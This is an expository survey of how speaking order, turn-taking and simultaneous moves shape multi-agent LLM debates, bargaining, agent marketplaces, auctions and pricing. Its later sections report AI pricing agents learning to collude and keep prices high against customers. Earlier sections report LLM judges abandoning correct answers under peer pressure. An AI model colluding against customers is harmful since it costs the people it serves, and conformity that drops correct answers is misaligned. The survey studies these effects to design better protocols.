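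Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that later opinions had more influence, which seems to be the opposite result. But their agents all answered independently before reading a list of one another's answers. Putting the correct answers at the end of the list improved accuracy by about 23% for a small Qwen model on logic and geometry tasks, and by 3–4% for GPT-4o-mini. The order of the list could affect only how much weight readers gave each answer, whereas in Xu and colleagues' discussions an early answer also influenced what later agents wrote.

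*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* compares independent and sequential answers to 1,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered independently, they gave the same verdict 66% of the time. When GPT-4.1 answered after reading Claude's verdict, they agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time. When Claude answered second, they agreed about 40% of the time.

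In the paper's statistical model, a verdict already given in the same round raised the odds that the next agent would choose it about ninefold for GPT-4.1 and fivefold for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It barely changed the odds for Claude and cut them by about half for DeepSeek-V3.2. Yet when GPT-4.1 answered independently first, it changed its verdict less often than the other two main models, in only about 3% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini. The same model can therefore appear independent or easily influenced, depending on whether it has already given an answer.

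Some models probably copy more errors when they answer in sequence than when they first answer independently, but none of these experiments measures this directly. The dilemmas have no correct answers, so the extra agreement could include good corrections as well as copied mistakes. Xu and colleagues used questions with correct answers but compared only sequential orders. A direct test would give the same team the same questions in both formats and count how often a wrong first answer replaced a right one.

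More discussion may sometimes weaken the influence of the first speaker. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders for a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. In the early rounds, all three agents leaned towards whichever partisan had spoken first, but by the closing remarks their attitudes were about the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, however, speaking order still had an effect after four rounds.

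Answering at the same time doesn't prevent conformity once agents have read each other's answers. In the October 2026 study, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate in simultaneous rounds. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Without a consensus requirement, minority judges gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (26% versus 18% of the time). *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) also found that language models follow their peers more closely than people do in group discussion.

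### Remedies for speaker-order bias

The easiest remedy is to randomise the order. This prevents one side from benefiting systematically over many debates, which is useful in training or when comparing models. But it doesn't make any single verdict less dependent on the order, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between random and fixed orders. Kenton and colleagues also tried judging each question in both orders, which doubled the computation and slightly reduced the variation but did not improve average accuracy. Judging both orders may still be worthwhile for an important decision, because a verdict that changes with the order is a warning sign, as in Kovařík and Carey's model.

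None of these studies tests a closing reply for the first speaker. Adding one after three ordinary rounds would let each side answer three speeches, but it would also give the first speaker the last word. Banning new evidence in that reply, as Liu and colleagues did in rebuttals, would limit that advantage.

Another option, also untested, is for the debaters to take turns in every round except the last, when each would submit a closing speech without seeing the other's. This would keep most of the direct exchange that turns allow. In a three-round debate, each side could answer two of the other's speeches, and neither would have the last word.

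Sealed opening statements have been only partly tested. Simultaneous debate seals every round, and Kenton and colleagues found that this did not improve accuracy. In the Reddit experiment, sealing the first answers prevented GPT-4.1 from following Claude's initial verdict, but it also made GPT-4.1 very unlikely to change its own verdict later. None of these studies sealed only the opening statements and then compared the rest of the debate with and without turns.

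A designer can also choose agents that copy less, or instruct them to. Xu and colleagues told the stronger model to be less agreeable when it spoke last. The team's accuracy rose from 66.4% to 68.1%, recovering about 70% of the accuracy lost by putting that model last. Telling the weaker models to be more agreeable as well gave the stronger one even more influence, but accuracy was lower, at 67.2%, evidently because the weaker models had something to contribute. This remedy also requires knowing which model is stronger. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) provides a benchmark, BenchForm, that designers can use to study how readily a model conforms before they put it in a group.

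Zhang and colleagues try to use the bias by putting the answer with the most agreement last, since nobody knows the correct answer in advance. Accuracy improved by 8.8% for the small Qwen model on logic questions and by 2% for GPT-4o-mini. This helps when the agents make different mistakes, but if most make the same one, that mistake goes last, where it has the most influence.

It may be better to count independent verdicts without further discussion. In the October 2026 study, the researchers grouped people's individual verdicts and took each group's majority as its answer. These answers were right 43% of the time before people read the debate and 63% afterwards. When some of the same people discussed the debate together, their individual accuracy barely changed, from 63% to 62%. For three copies of Claude, a discussion that had to end in consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

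In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. A minority judge in those panels was more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one.

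## What does the order of offers do to bargaining and markets between agents?

Two bargaining agents have no judge to decide between them, so they have to agree. The rules about who can make an offer and when can change what they agree on, or whether they agree at all. Bargaining theory also gives the strongest case for turns, because under some conditions alternating offers lead to exactly one split, while simultaneous demands can lead to almost any split.

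### Simultaneous demands

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent would gain $100 between them by trading. In a game that John Nash analysed in 1953, they simultaneously name the amount each wants. If the two demands add up to $100 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything.

If the seller demands $70, the buyer can do no better than demand $30, and if the buyer demands $30, the seller can do no better than demand $70. Those demands are therefore an equilibrium, but so are $50 and $50, or $99 and $1. Both agents demanding the full $100 and getting nothing is also an equilibrium, because neither can gain by lowering only its own demand. An auditor who knows only that the agents play an equilibrium can't rule out any split.

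Nash suggested a way to choose among the equilibria. If the agents are slightly unsure how much there is to divide, the equilibria in which they trade cluster around the split that maximises the product of their gains, here $50 each. That prediction depends on what the agents are unsure about, which an auditor would rarely know.

### Alternating offers

In Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 goes first. Player 2 either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counteroffer one round later. This can go on forever, but each round of delay multiplies the value of a share by λ₁ for Player 1 and λ₂ for Player 2, both below 1.

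Let x be Player 1's share when it proposes and y be Player 2's share when it proposes. By refusing, Player 2 would get y a round later, which is worth λ₂y now. Player 1 therefore offers exactly λ₂y and keeps x = 1 − λ₂y. In the same way, y = 1 − λ₁x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − λ₂) / (1 − λ₁λ₂).

This assumes that a player gets the same share every time it proposes. Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed with a short argument that no other subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. Let M be the most that Player 1 could get as proposer in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. Player 2 never has to offer more than λ₁M, so it gets at least 1 − λ₁M when it proposes, and in the round before, it refuses any share smaller than λ₂(1 − λ₁M). Player 1 therefore can't get more than 1 − λ₂(1 − λ₁M), so M is at most x. The same reasoning, applied to the least Player 1 could get as proposer, shows that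 this minimum is at least x.

| Discount factors (Player 1, Player 2) | Player 1's share if it opens | Player 1's share if Player 2 opens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 50.3% | 49.7% |

Patience matters more than the first move. As *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out, the opener's advantage disappears as both sides' discount factors approach 1, and they are likely to be close to 1 if a round takes a few seconds. But small differences in patience still affect the split. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the more patient side gets 67% of the surplus if it opens.

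Some agents already use the formula directly. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a negotiator in which a solver calculates the offer and a language model writes only the accompanying message.

### Conditions for a unique split

The split depends heavily on how delay costs each side money. Rubinstein shows that if each side pays a fixed cost per round, instead of losing a percentage of the pie's value, the side with the lower cost gets the whole pie when it makes the first offer, even if it pays one cent per round and the other side pays two.

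Mao (2015), in *Subgame Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model with Deterministic Procedures*, proves that any fixed order of proposers gives a unique equilibrium, so strict alternation isn't necessary for one. The split may still be very unequal. If one agent makes every offer, it takes everything, because the other has no turn of its own to wait for.

Small additions to the rules can change the result or make it unpredictable again. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) lets both sides visibly commit to a minimum share before each round. With tiny commitment costs and a long horizon, this reverses the shares, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the opener gets 47.4% and the responder 52.6%. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the two sides keep dealing with each other between offers, as when a supplier can slow its deliveries during price talks.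 Only some of these games have a unique equilibrium.

A known last round changes the split most. Whoever makes the last offer can keep almost everything, since the other side gets nothing by refusing. With two rounds and factors of 0.9, Player 2 would take the whole pie in round two, so Player 1 must offer 90% in round one. Working backwards gives the opener these shares:

| Rounds allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 | No limit |
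|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opener's share** | 100% | 10% | 91% | 18.1% | 73.0% | 34.3% | 52.6% |

Changing the limit from nine rounds to ten therefore more than halves the opener's share, at least if the agents reason this way. One remedy is to give the negotiation a 10% chance of ending after each refusal. The agents then never know whether an offer is the last, and the risk has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9.

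### Protocols for software negotiators

Researchers who build negotiating software mostly use turns. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) calls stacked alternating offers the most widely adopted protocol for three or more agents. Under this protocol, if Ann proposes a deal, Bob can accept it, replace it with his own proposal or walk away, and then Carol has the same options. They have a deal once everyone else has accepted the latest proposal, and a new proposal cancels the earlier acceptances. The version in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) has a 60-second deadline, so neither side knows who will make the last offer.

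In the monotonic concession protocol, which Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin studied in the 1990s, both agents make proposals simultaneously. If one agent likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, they have a deal. If not, each agent either repeats its proposal or makes one that is better for the other, and the talks fail if both repeat.

In one common bargaining strategy, the agent that would lose the smaller share of its demand by giving in makes the next concession. Suppose a seller and a buyer are dividing $100, and the seller wants $80 while the buyer wants $70. Accepting the buyer's proposal would cost the seller $50 of its $80, or 62.5%. Accepting the seller's would cost the buyer $50 of its $70, or 71.4%. The seller therefore concedes next. Repeating this leads towards an equal split, but near the end both agents may stand to lose the same share, and each would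 rather wait for the other to concede. If both wait, they lose the deal over the last dollar. Alternating offers avoid this failure because only one agent decides at a time.

Taking turns can't remove the losses that come from private information. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) traces the theory of simultaneous offers with private values to Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, who analysed a buyer and a seller sending sealed prices in 1983. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and they trade halfway between their prices if the buyer's price is higher. In the best-known equilibrium, the buyer bids so low and the seller asks so high that they trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least $25. They still capture 84% of the possible gains. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite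 proved that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can do better on average in this case, whatever the order of moves.

### Who opens when language models negotiate

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, varied who made the first offer in 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller alternated offers for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew the demand for the product, but both knew each other's discount factors.

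Who made the first offer made little difference. Buyers got 54.1% of the gains when they went first and 52.8% when the seller did. The equilibrium Liang and Xu used as a benchmark implies a gap of about four points. The models also seem not to have worked backwards from the tenth round. With equal discount factors of 0.9 and no private information, doing so would have left the side that went first with only 34.3%.

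The models responded to patience, but less than half as strongly as the benchmark predicts. Buyers got 71% when they were much more patient than the seller and 40% when they were much less patient, compared with predictions of about 91% and 13%. Patience explains 90% of the variation that the design accounts for, but this is only about 14% of all the variation in the split. Much of the rest depended on the model. Buyers averaged 70% with Alibaba's models and 40% with OpenAI's.

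The discount factors were also only numbers in a prompt. When a seller's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned the seller more if the prompt gave 0.9 instead. Owners therefore have a reason to overstate their agents' patience, which gives opponents grounds to doubt any patience an agent claims.

Other experiments have found that making the first offer is an advantage. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), GPT and Gemini models haggled over a camera and agreed on a lower average price when the buyer made the first offer. Higher initial prices also led to higher agreed prices. Liang and Xu's buyers and sellers bargained over both quantity and payment and knew what delay would cost, so the first number may have influenced them less.

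The size of the first offer may matter even when who makes it doesn't. In Liang and Xu's buyer-first negotiations, the correlation between the opening and final payments was above 0.6 for each type of buyer. This could partly be because a model that starts low also holds out for a low price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) gives more reason to suspect anchoring. Its agents accurately worked out what the other side wanted, but their agreements still depended heavily on the opening offers.

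Language models don't fully exploit a last offer either. In the ultimatum game, one player makes a single offer and the other can only accept or refuse. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents offered 41 out of 100 on average, similar to what people offer. Over ten rounds, the average offer fell from 40 to about 27. An auditor who saw only the first round might underestimate how much power the proposer has.

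### Time limits and structured offers

A time limit can cause more trouble than a known last turn. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.1 agents negotiate a job contract in four to six minutes. The simulation timed messages at 150 words a minute, so an average message took about 37 seconds and each pair had time for roughly six to ten messages.

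When the pairs were told the time limit only at the start, 4% reached a deal, and 32% did when each message showed the time remaining. When the limit was five to nine messages instead, at least 98% reached a deal. Such a limit gives one agent the last offer, but these agents could at least keep track of it.

Structured turns made a smaller difference in Albayaydh and Zhao's *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), which added rules for alternating offers to Google's Agent2Agent protocol. The protocol governs how agents exchange messages but not how they bargain. All the structured negotiations succeeded, compared with about 97% of free conversations for one model and 93% for another. With 30 trials per condition, the difference was only one or two negotiations.

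### Magentic Marketplace

When several sellers can make offers, the order in which the offers arrive may matter more than who opens each conversation. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Each customer had an assistant agent that could search for businesses, message them and pay for one of their proposals. The businesses had agents that answered questions and sent proposals, and no agent had to wait for a turn.

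The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all synthetic. Customers wanted one to three menu items or services from a business that met one or two other requirements, such as outdoor seating. An order was worth twice the average price of the items if it met every requirement, and nothing otherwise, so an assistant could gain by finding a cheaper business but lost money if it bought the wrong thing.

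GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when the search tool returned the three best matches, but did worse when they had to write their own searches. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 using minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

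Bansal and colleagues found that the order in which proposals arrived had a large effect on every model, while a business's position in the search results hardly affected GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Assistants chose the first proposal 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but the advantage was smaller in some cases. For example, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

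These percentages don't show how much customers lost. An assistant that accepts the first of three equally good offers loses nothing and saves time. But it may also accept a poor offer before a better one arrives. Bansal and colleagues suspect this partly explains why more search results made customers worse off, but they didn't isolate the cause. If assistants behave this way, a business may gain more from answering a second sooner than from lowering its price.

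Alternation wouldn't solve this problem. An assistant that negotiated with one business at a time would still have to decide whether to stop before hearing from the next, and the first business in the queue would have the advantage.

### Collecting offers in batches

Stock exchanges have had a similar problem for years. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) criticises markets that process orders one at a time as they arrive. Suppose news raises the value of a share to $10.10 while a trading firm's offer to sell at $10.00 is still open. The firm sends a cancellation just as nine equally fast rivals send orders to buy. One message has to come first, and nine times out of ten it is a rival's. The firm has to charge all its customers more to cover such losses.

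Traders respond by paying for speed. A private cable between Chicago and the New York area, completed in 2010 for about $300 million, cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13.

Budish and colleagues propose holding an auction every tenth of a second instead. The exchange would collect the orders from each interval, keep them sealed and execute trades at a single price. If the firm's old offer is still there, the nine rivals have to outbid one another for it, which pushes the price towards $10.10. Being a tenth of a millisecond faster helps only if the news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond of an interval, which happens 0.1% of the time. In a letter to a US regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim add that batching allows for the limits of computers, while continuous markets are designed as if computers were infinitely fast.

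Batching can also improve who trades with whom. Suppose three sellers have costs of $7, $9 and $11, and three buyers have values of $8, $10 and $12. If each seller arrives with the buyer whose value is $1 above the seller's cost, and they trade immediately, the three trades gain $3 in total. A batch auction would match the two buyers with the highest values to the two sellers with the lowest costs, at a price between $9 and $10, and those two trades would gain $6 in total.

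A marketplace for language-model agents could collect proposals for, say, 30 seconds before showing them to the customer's assistant in random order. A proposal sent after two seconds would then have no advantage over one sent after 20. The customer would have to wait, and some sellers might miss the deadline, but a short delay matters less when ordering from a restaurant than when trading shares.

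Putting offers in random order would remove the reward for speed, but the assistant might still choose badly. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), agents chose between software tools with identical descriptions, and the first tool's share was about 72 percentage points higher, though Claude preferred the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also found that shopping agents strongly preferred early options. A platform could test an assistant for this kind of bias by showing it the same offers in different orders. *PriceBench* (2026) similarly requires a model to pass an ordering test before interpreting the model's choices as preferences.

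### Why an open auction may be easier to trust

Sealed offers also have a drawback: bidders may not understand or trust how their offers are handled. In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder can never gain by bidding something other than its true value, but this is hard to see. Depending on the other bids, a bidder with a value of $50 might bid $60 and win for $10, or bid $50 and win nothing. To realise that bidding $60 never helps, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of opposing bids.

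In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017), the economist Shengwu Li shows why an ascending auction is simpler for bidders than a sealed second-price auction. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Suppose a bidder values the item at $50. If it quits at $30, it gets nothing, and if it plans to stay until $50, it does no worse than that. Past $50, it can only break even or lose. Li calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the first point where it differs from any alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. Quitting at one's true value meets this condition in an ascending auction, but bidding one's true value in a sealed second-price auction doesn't. People in Li's experiments also bid closer to their true values in the ascending auction.

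Language models may need this help too. In Albayaydh and Zhao's sealed auctions, where truthful bidding was optimal, one model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The other did so only once, though its bids were usually close. With both models, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. These trials don't show whether an ascending auction would make the second model bid more truthfully.

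The seller may cheat as well. Besides placing fake bids, a seller who communicates with each bidder privately can simply overstate the second-highest bid, and the winner has no way to check. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the seller has no reason to deviate in ways that no single bidder could detect. In their model, an auction that maximises the seller's revenue can have at most two of three properties:

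| Auction | One sealed bid each | Truthful bidding is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so the seller can't misreport the price. But bidders have to guess how far below their values to bid.

An ascending auction is credible because faking a rival is risky for the seller. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and the seller's minimum price is $50. If the second-last bidder quits at $70, the seller can sell for $70 immediately. If it instead pretends the rival is still bidding until the price reaches $75, there is a one-in-six chance that the last bidder quits first and the seller loses the sale. Faking the rival would therefore earn the seller only $62.50 on average. *Dynamic Threats to Credible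 Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) finds that when the seller privately knows its own costs, even the best first-price auction is no longer credible, while an ascending auction can be.

However, open auctions take several rounds, which Akbarpour and Li note is too slow for some internet advertising. Visible bids can also help agents collude if they meet repeatedly. A platform may be able to avoid both problems, because the conflict between the three properties depends on bidders communicating privately with the seller. If bidders publish encrypted bids and open them together after the deadline, everyone can check the second price. The seller could still submit many fake bids and open only those just below the winner's. To prevent this, the platform could require a deposit with every bid and keep it if the bid isn't opened.

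## Does alternation make agents cooperate, or collude?

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can react to what the other did last time. When they take turns, each can count on the other's last move staying in place while it responds. Two agents on the same team can use this to get out of a bad arrangement, but two sellers can use it to keep prices high.

### Escaping a bad convention

The two agents choosing a data format each get 2 if both use A, 1 if both use B, and 0 otherwise. Suppose they choose every round, with no last round, and both have always used B. If they choose simultaneously, staying with B forever is an equilibrium however patient they are, because an agent that tried A alone would get 0, and the other would have no reason to expect A again in the next round.

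Now suppose they take turns, and each choice stays in force until that agent's next turn. If Alice switches to A, both get 0 in that round. But Bob knows she will still be using A in the next round, so he gets 2 by switching and 0 by staying with B. With a discount factor λ, Alice's average over all rounds is 2λ if she switches and 1 if she stays with B forever, so she should switch if λ is above 1/2. If she waits for Bob to switch first, her average is 1 − λ + 2λ². With λ = 0.9, that is 1.72, compared with 1.8 for switching now.

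Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, study pure coordination games, in which all players always receive the same payoff. They prove that in every such game, if players alternate moves and are patient enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to the best payoff.

The proof has to rule out threats, since Bob could try to punish Alice for using A. Let v be the lowest payoff that any such equilibrium gives once both use A. Whoever moves next can keep using A, which gives 2 now and at least v afterwards. So v ≥ 2(1 − λ) + λv, which means v ≥ 2, and nobody can get more than 2. Threats fail because punishing Alice lowers Bob's payoff exactly as much as hers.

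The theorem covers any finite number of players, whether they move in strict turns or at random times, provided that no two ever move at once. Players must discount future payoffs, because the argument fails if they care only about their long-run average. They must also have identical payoffs. A 1995 theorem by Prajit Dutta implies that when interests differ even slightly, very patient players who alternate can sustain almost any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself, so bad conventions become possible again.

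Moderate patience can still rule out worse outcomes if the players agree on which outcome is best. Suppose the best outcome is worth 4 to each player, the worst is worth 0, and no other outcome is worth more than 1 to either. Lagunoff and Matsui's condition then guarantees the best outcome for discount factors between 0.25 and about 0.53. Calcagno, Lovo and colleagues (2018) study players who can revise their plans at random moments before a deadline, when the final plans take effect. If two players agree on the best outcome, that outcome is the only equilibrium result. If each prefers a different equilibrium, the result depends on the payoffs and on how often each can revise.

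Coding agents that one company rewards for the same finished program come close to meeting the original condition. Agents with different owners usually don't.

### Recovering from a mistake

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) compares simultaneous and alternating versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to raise the other's by more. The players remember only each side's last move. If nobody makes mistakes, the same strategies sustain full cooperation in both versions.

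Mistakes change this. The strategy "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats its last action if the other player cooperated and switches if the other defected. Suppose Alice and Bob both use it, and Alice defects by mistake. If they move simultaneously, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the one after. If they alternate, Bob responds by defecting, Alice cooperates, Bob defects again, Alice defects and Bob cooperates. From then on, only every third move is cooperative, until another mistake happens to break the pattern.

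A strategy called "firm but fair" does better when players take turns. A player using it defects only if they cooperated last time and the other player defected. If Alice defects by mistake, Bob defects once, she cooperates, and he returns to cooperating. But if she always cooperates after they have both defected, Bob can save c by withholding a favour after each of her mistakes, and he loses nothing. To remove this temptation, she should cooperate after mutual defection only with probability q. Retaliating then still saves Bob c, but he forgoes b with probability 1 − q, so he breaks even at q = 1 − c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, that is 2/3, falling to about 65% if players make mistakes 2% of the time.

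Park and colleagues prove that when players take turns and occasionally make mistakes, every strategy of this kind that sustains cooperation must randomise. Simulations from 1994, including some by Nowak and Karl Sigmund, had already suggested that players need to be more forgiving when they alternate. Alternation also makes cooperation less secure, because other cooperative strategies can spread through the population by chance. One of these is unconditional cooperation, which defectors can exploit. In the simultaneous game, win-stay, lose-shift resists such invasions if b is more than twice c and mistakes are rare.

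In simulated populations whose members copied successful players, the simultaneous and alternating versions produced almost the same amount of cooperation when players made no mistakes. With a 2% error rate, the simultaneous version produced more. Both versions used the same payoffs and copying rules, so the comparison isolates the effect of move order, though only for very simple players. When the players used pure strategies with a memory of two rounds, the amount of cooperation hardly differed between the versions.

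Turns make these strategies easier to audit. To find out whether anyone can gain by deviating from a strategy, an auditor only has to test it against four opponents: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that copies its last move and one that does the opposite. These four tests are enough only if the players alternate.

### Sellers that price in turn

When two sellers cooperate, they may be colluding against their customers. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1988 how taking turns to set prices can support such collusion. In their model, two firms sell the same product and alternate in setting a price, which then stays fixed for two periods. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, or half from each if the prices are equal.

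Suppose two firms produce at no cost, customers buy 1 − p units at price p, and prices move in steps of 1/6. If the firms set prices simultaneously and only once, competition would push the price down to 0 or 1/6. A monopolist would charge 1/2, and if both firms charge that, each earns 0.125 per period. A firm that cuts its price to 1/3 earns 0.222 at first, about 0.097 more. But if its rival responds with 1/6, the firm sells nothing in the next period and forgoes the 0.125 it would have earned, in addition to whatever it costs to get the price back up. Patient firms therefore have a reason to keep the price at 1/2. Each needs to know only the other's current price, because a price cut is still in effect when the rival responds.

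Maskin and Tirole also found equilibria with price cycles, in which the firms undercut each other until one raises its price and the undercutting starts again. If the firms value the future enough, permanently charging the lowest prices is no longer optimal from some positions.

Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2018) tested whether programs would learn such behaviour by themselves. The two sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for each action in each situation and corrects it by trial and error. Each seller chose among seven prices from 0 to 1, saw only the other's current price, and had a discount factor of 0.95. They picked prices at random at first, then experimented less and less.

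After 500,000 periods, 667 of the 1,000 runs had ended in a collusive equilibrium. In these runs the price was steady, profits were above the competitive level, and neither seller could gain by changing its strategy. Klein set the competitive level at 0.061 per period for each seller, the average profit over the most competitive price cycle. In 241 of the 667 runs, the sellers earned the full monopoly profit. When Klein forced one seller in these 241 runs to cut its price, the other cut too, and the first lost more than it had gained. Prices then returned to the monopoly level within a few periods.

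With 25 possible prices, almost no runs ended in equilibrium. Prices usually fell in small steps and then jumped. The same seller always made the costly jump, and the other took advantage of it. Average profits still exceeded the competitive benchmark.

Real sellers may never have time to learn this. If one of Klein's sellers changed its price every hour, 500,000 periods would take 57 years. *Artificial Collusion* similarly criticizes Q-learning for finding collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm's goals.

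### Collusion without turns

*AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) had already reported high prices among Q-learning sellers that set prices simultaneously, so collusion doesn't require alternation. Those sellers remembered both firms' previous prices and learned to punish price cuts. Taking turns let Klein's sellers learn to punish price cuts with less memory.

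Klein suggested that in his market, making sellers update simultaneously would prevent collusion if they also couldn't use past prices. Newer experiments suggest this advice is risky. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let two Q-learning sellers change their prices at random times. They varied how often both sellers did so at once, while keeping the average number of price changes per seller the same. The table shows the results for the lowest and highest rates of simultaneous changes, depending on what each seller could see.

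| Each seller sees | Prices always change together | Prices never change together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its rival | High prices if sellers rarely experiment | Hardly any collusion |
| The rival's average price since its own last change | Collusion | Profits barely above those from random pricing |
| The rival's current price | Collusion | Still strong collusion |

Sellers that can't see each other's prices can still reach high prices by learning in step. When both charge low prices for a while, both programs lower their estimates of what low prices earn. If both then try a high price at the same time, both profit and keep it. If only one tries it, that seller loses customers and soon returns to a low price.

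This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of alternation on learning programs, but sellers moved in random order, so the same one could move several times in a row. Its results suggest that a platform could reduce collusion by letting sellers update separately and showing them averages instead of current prices. Separate updates alone would do little to reduce collusion if each seller could immediately see and respond to a rival's new price.

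Conjeaud and colleagues relate this to petrol prices. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to change their prices simultaneously once a day, and most academic studies associate the rule with higher prices. Germany publishes station prices without requiring simultaneous changes, and competition there increased. The two markets differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

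### Unequal speeds

Sellers in real markets rarely take strict turns. In hourly data from five large online retailers, *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2021) found that each firm changed its prices at regular intervals, but the intervals differed between firms. Their later model, in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, shows that one fast seller can raise prices without its rival's cooperation if it can also commit to a pricing rule.

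For example, suppose customers arrive evenly through the day and will pay up to $10 for an item that costs either seller $5. The slow seller sets its price each morning, and the fast one can change its price every hour. If the slow seller charges $10, the fast one charges $9.99 for 20 hours and leaves the market to its rival for the other four. If the slow seller charges anything between $5 and $10, the fast one undercuts it all day. A slow seller that cares only about today's profit will charge $10, and the fast seller will get five-sixths of the customers, compared with half if the two had colluded and split the market equally. Brown and MacKay likewise find that the fast seller can earn more than it would from full collusion, and that customers can end up worse off too.

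Strict alternation would remove the speed advantage, because both sellers could change prices equally often. They might still learn to collude, as in Klein's market.

A seller can also earn more by learning slowly. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) analyses two sellers that start with high prices and whose programs are certain to end up at the competitive price. In its example, each seller earns 8 if both prices are high and −1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 9 and the other −3. Switching to a low price therefore gains a seller 1 if its rival's price is high but 2 if it is low, so a seller that cuts its price sooner makes its rival cut sooner too. Against a rival with a learning rate of 1, a seller does best with a rate of about 0.91. This result concerns how fast the programs learn, not how often they may change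 their prices.

### Language-model sellers

Experiments with language models have mostly varied what the agents see. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), models competed to sell identical goods. When two copies of the same model set a price every period and saw the full history of both sellers' prices, customers kept 15% of the gains from trade. When the copies saw only summaries of their own results and updated their pricing plans every 25 or 50 periods, customers kept 95%.

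Bichler and colleagues tested which differences mattered by changing the set-up step by step in a second market, where the products weren't identical. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, and so did summarising the history. Asking for a set of probabilities instead of one price didn't have that effect. Each condition had five runs, and the results of hiding the price and summarising the history varied widely between runs.

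Hiding prices didn't always work. In one run with two differently configured agents, the agent that couldn't see its rival's price worked out from its own sales that high prices were profitable. It earned 71% of the total profit in the last 100 periods by mostly pricing just below the other agent, which kept returning to a high price.

None of these comparisons varies the order of moves. Each model's prompt in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) specifies that all firms set prices simultaneously. The neural-network sellers in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) also price simultaneously, and the paper leaves sequential pricing to future work. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that models of different sizes can settle into leader and follower roles, with the larger model anchoring the high price. So a price leader can emerge even if the protocol doesn't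 designate one.

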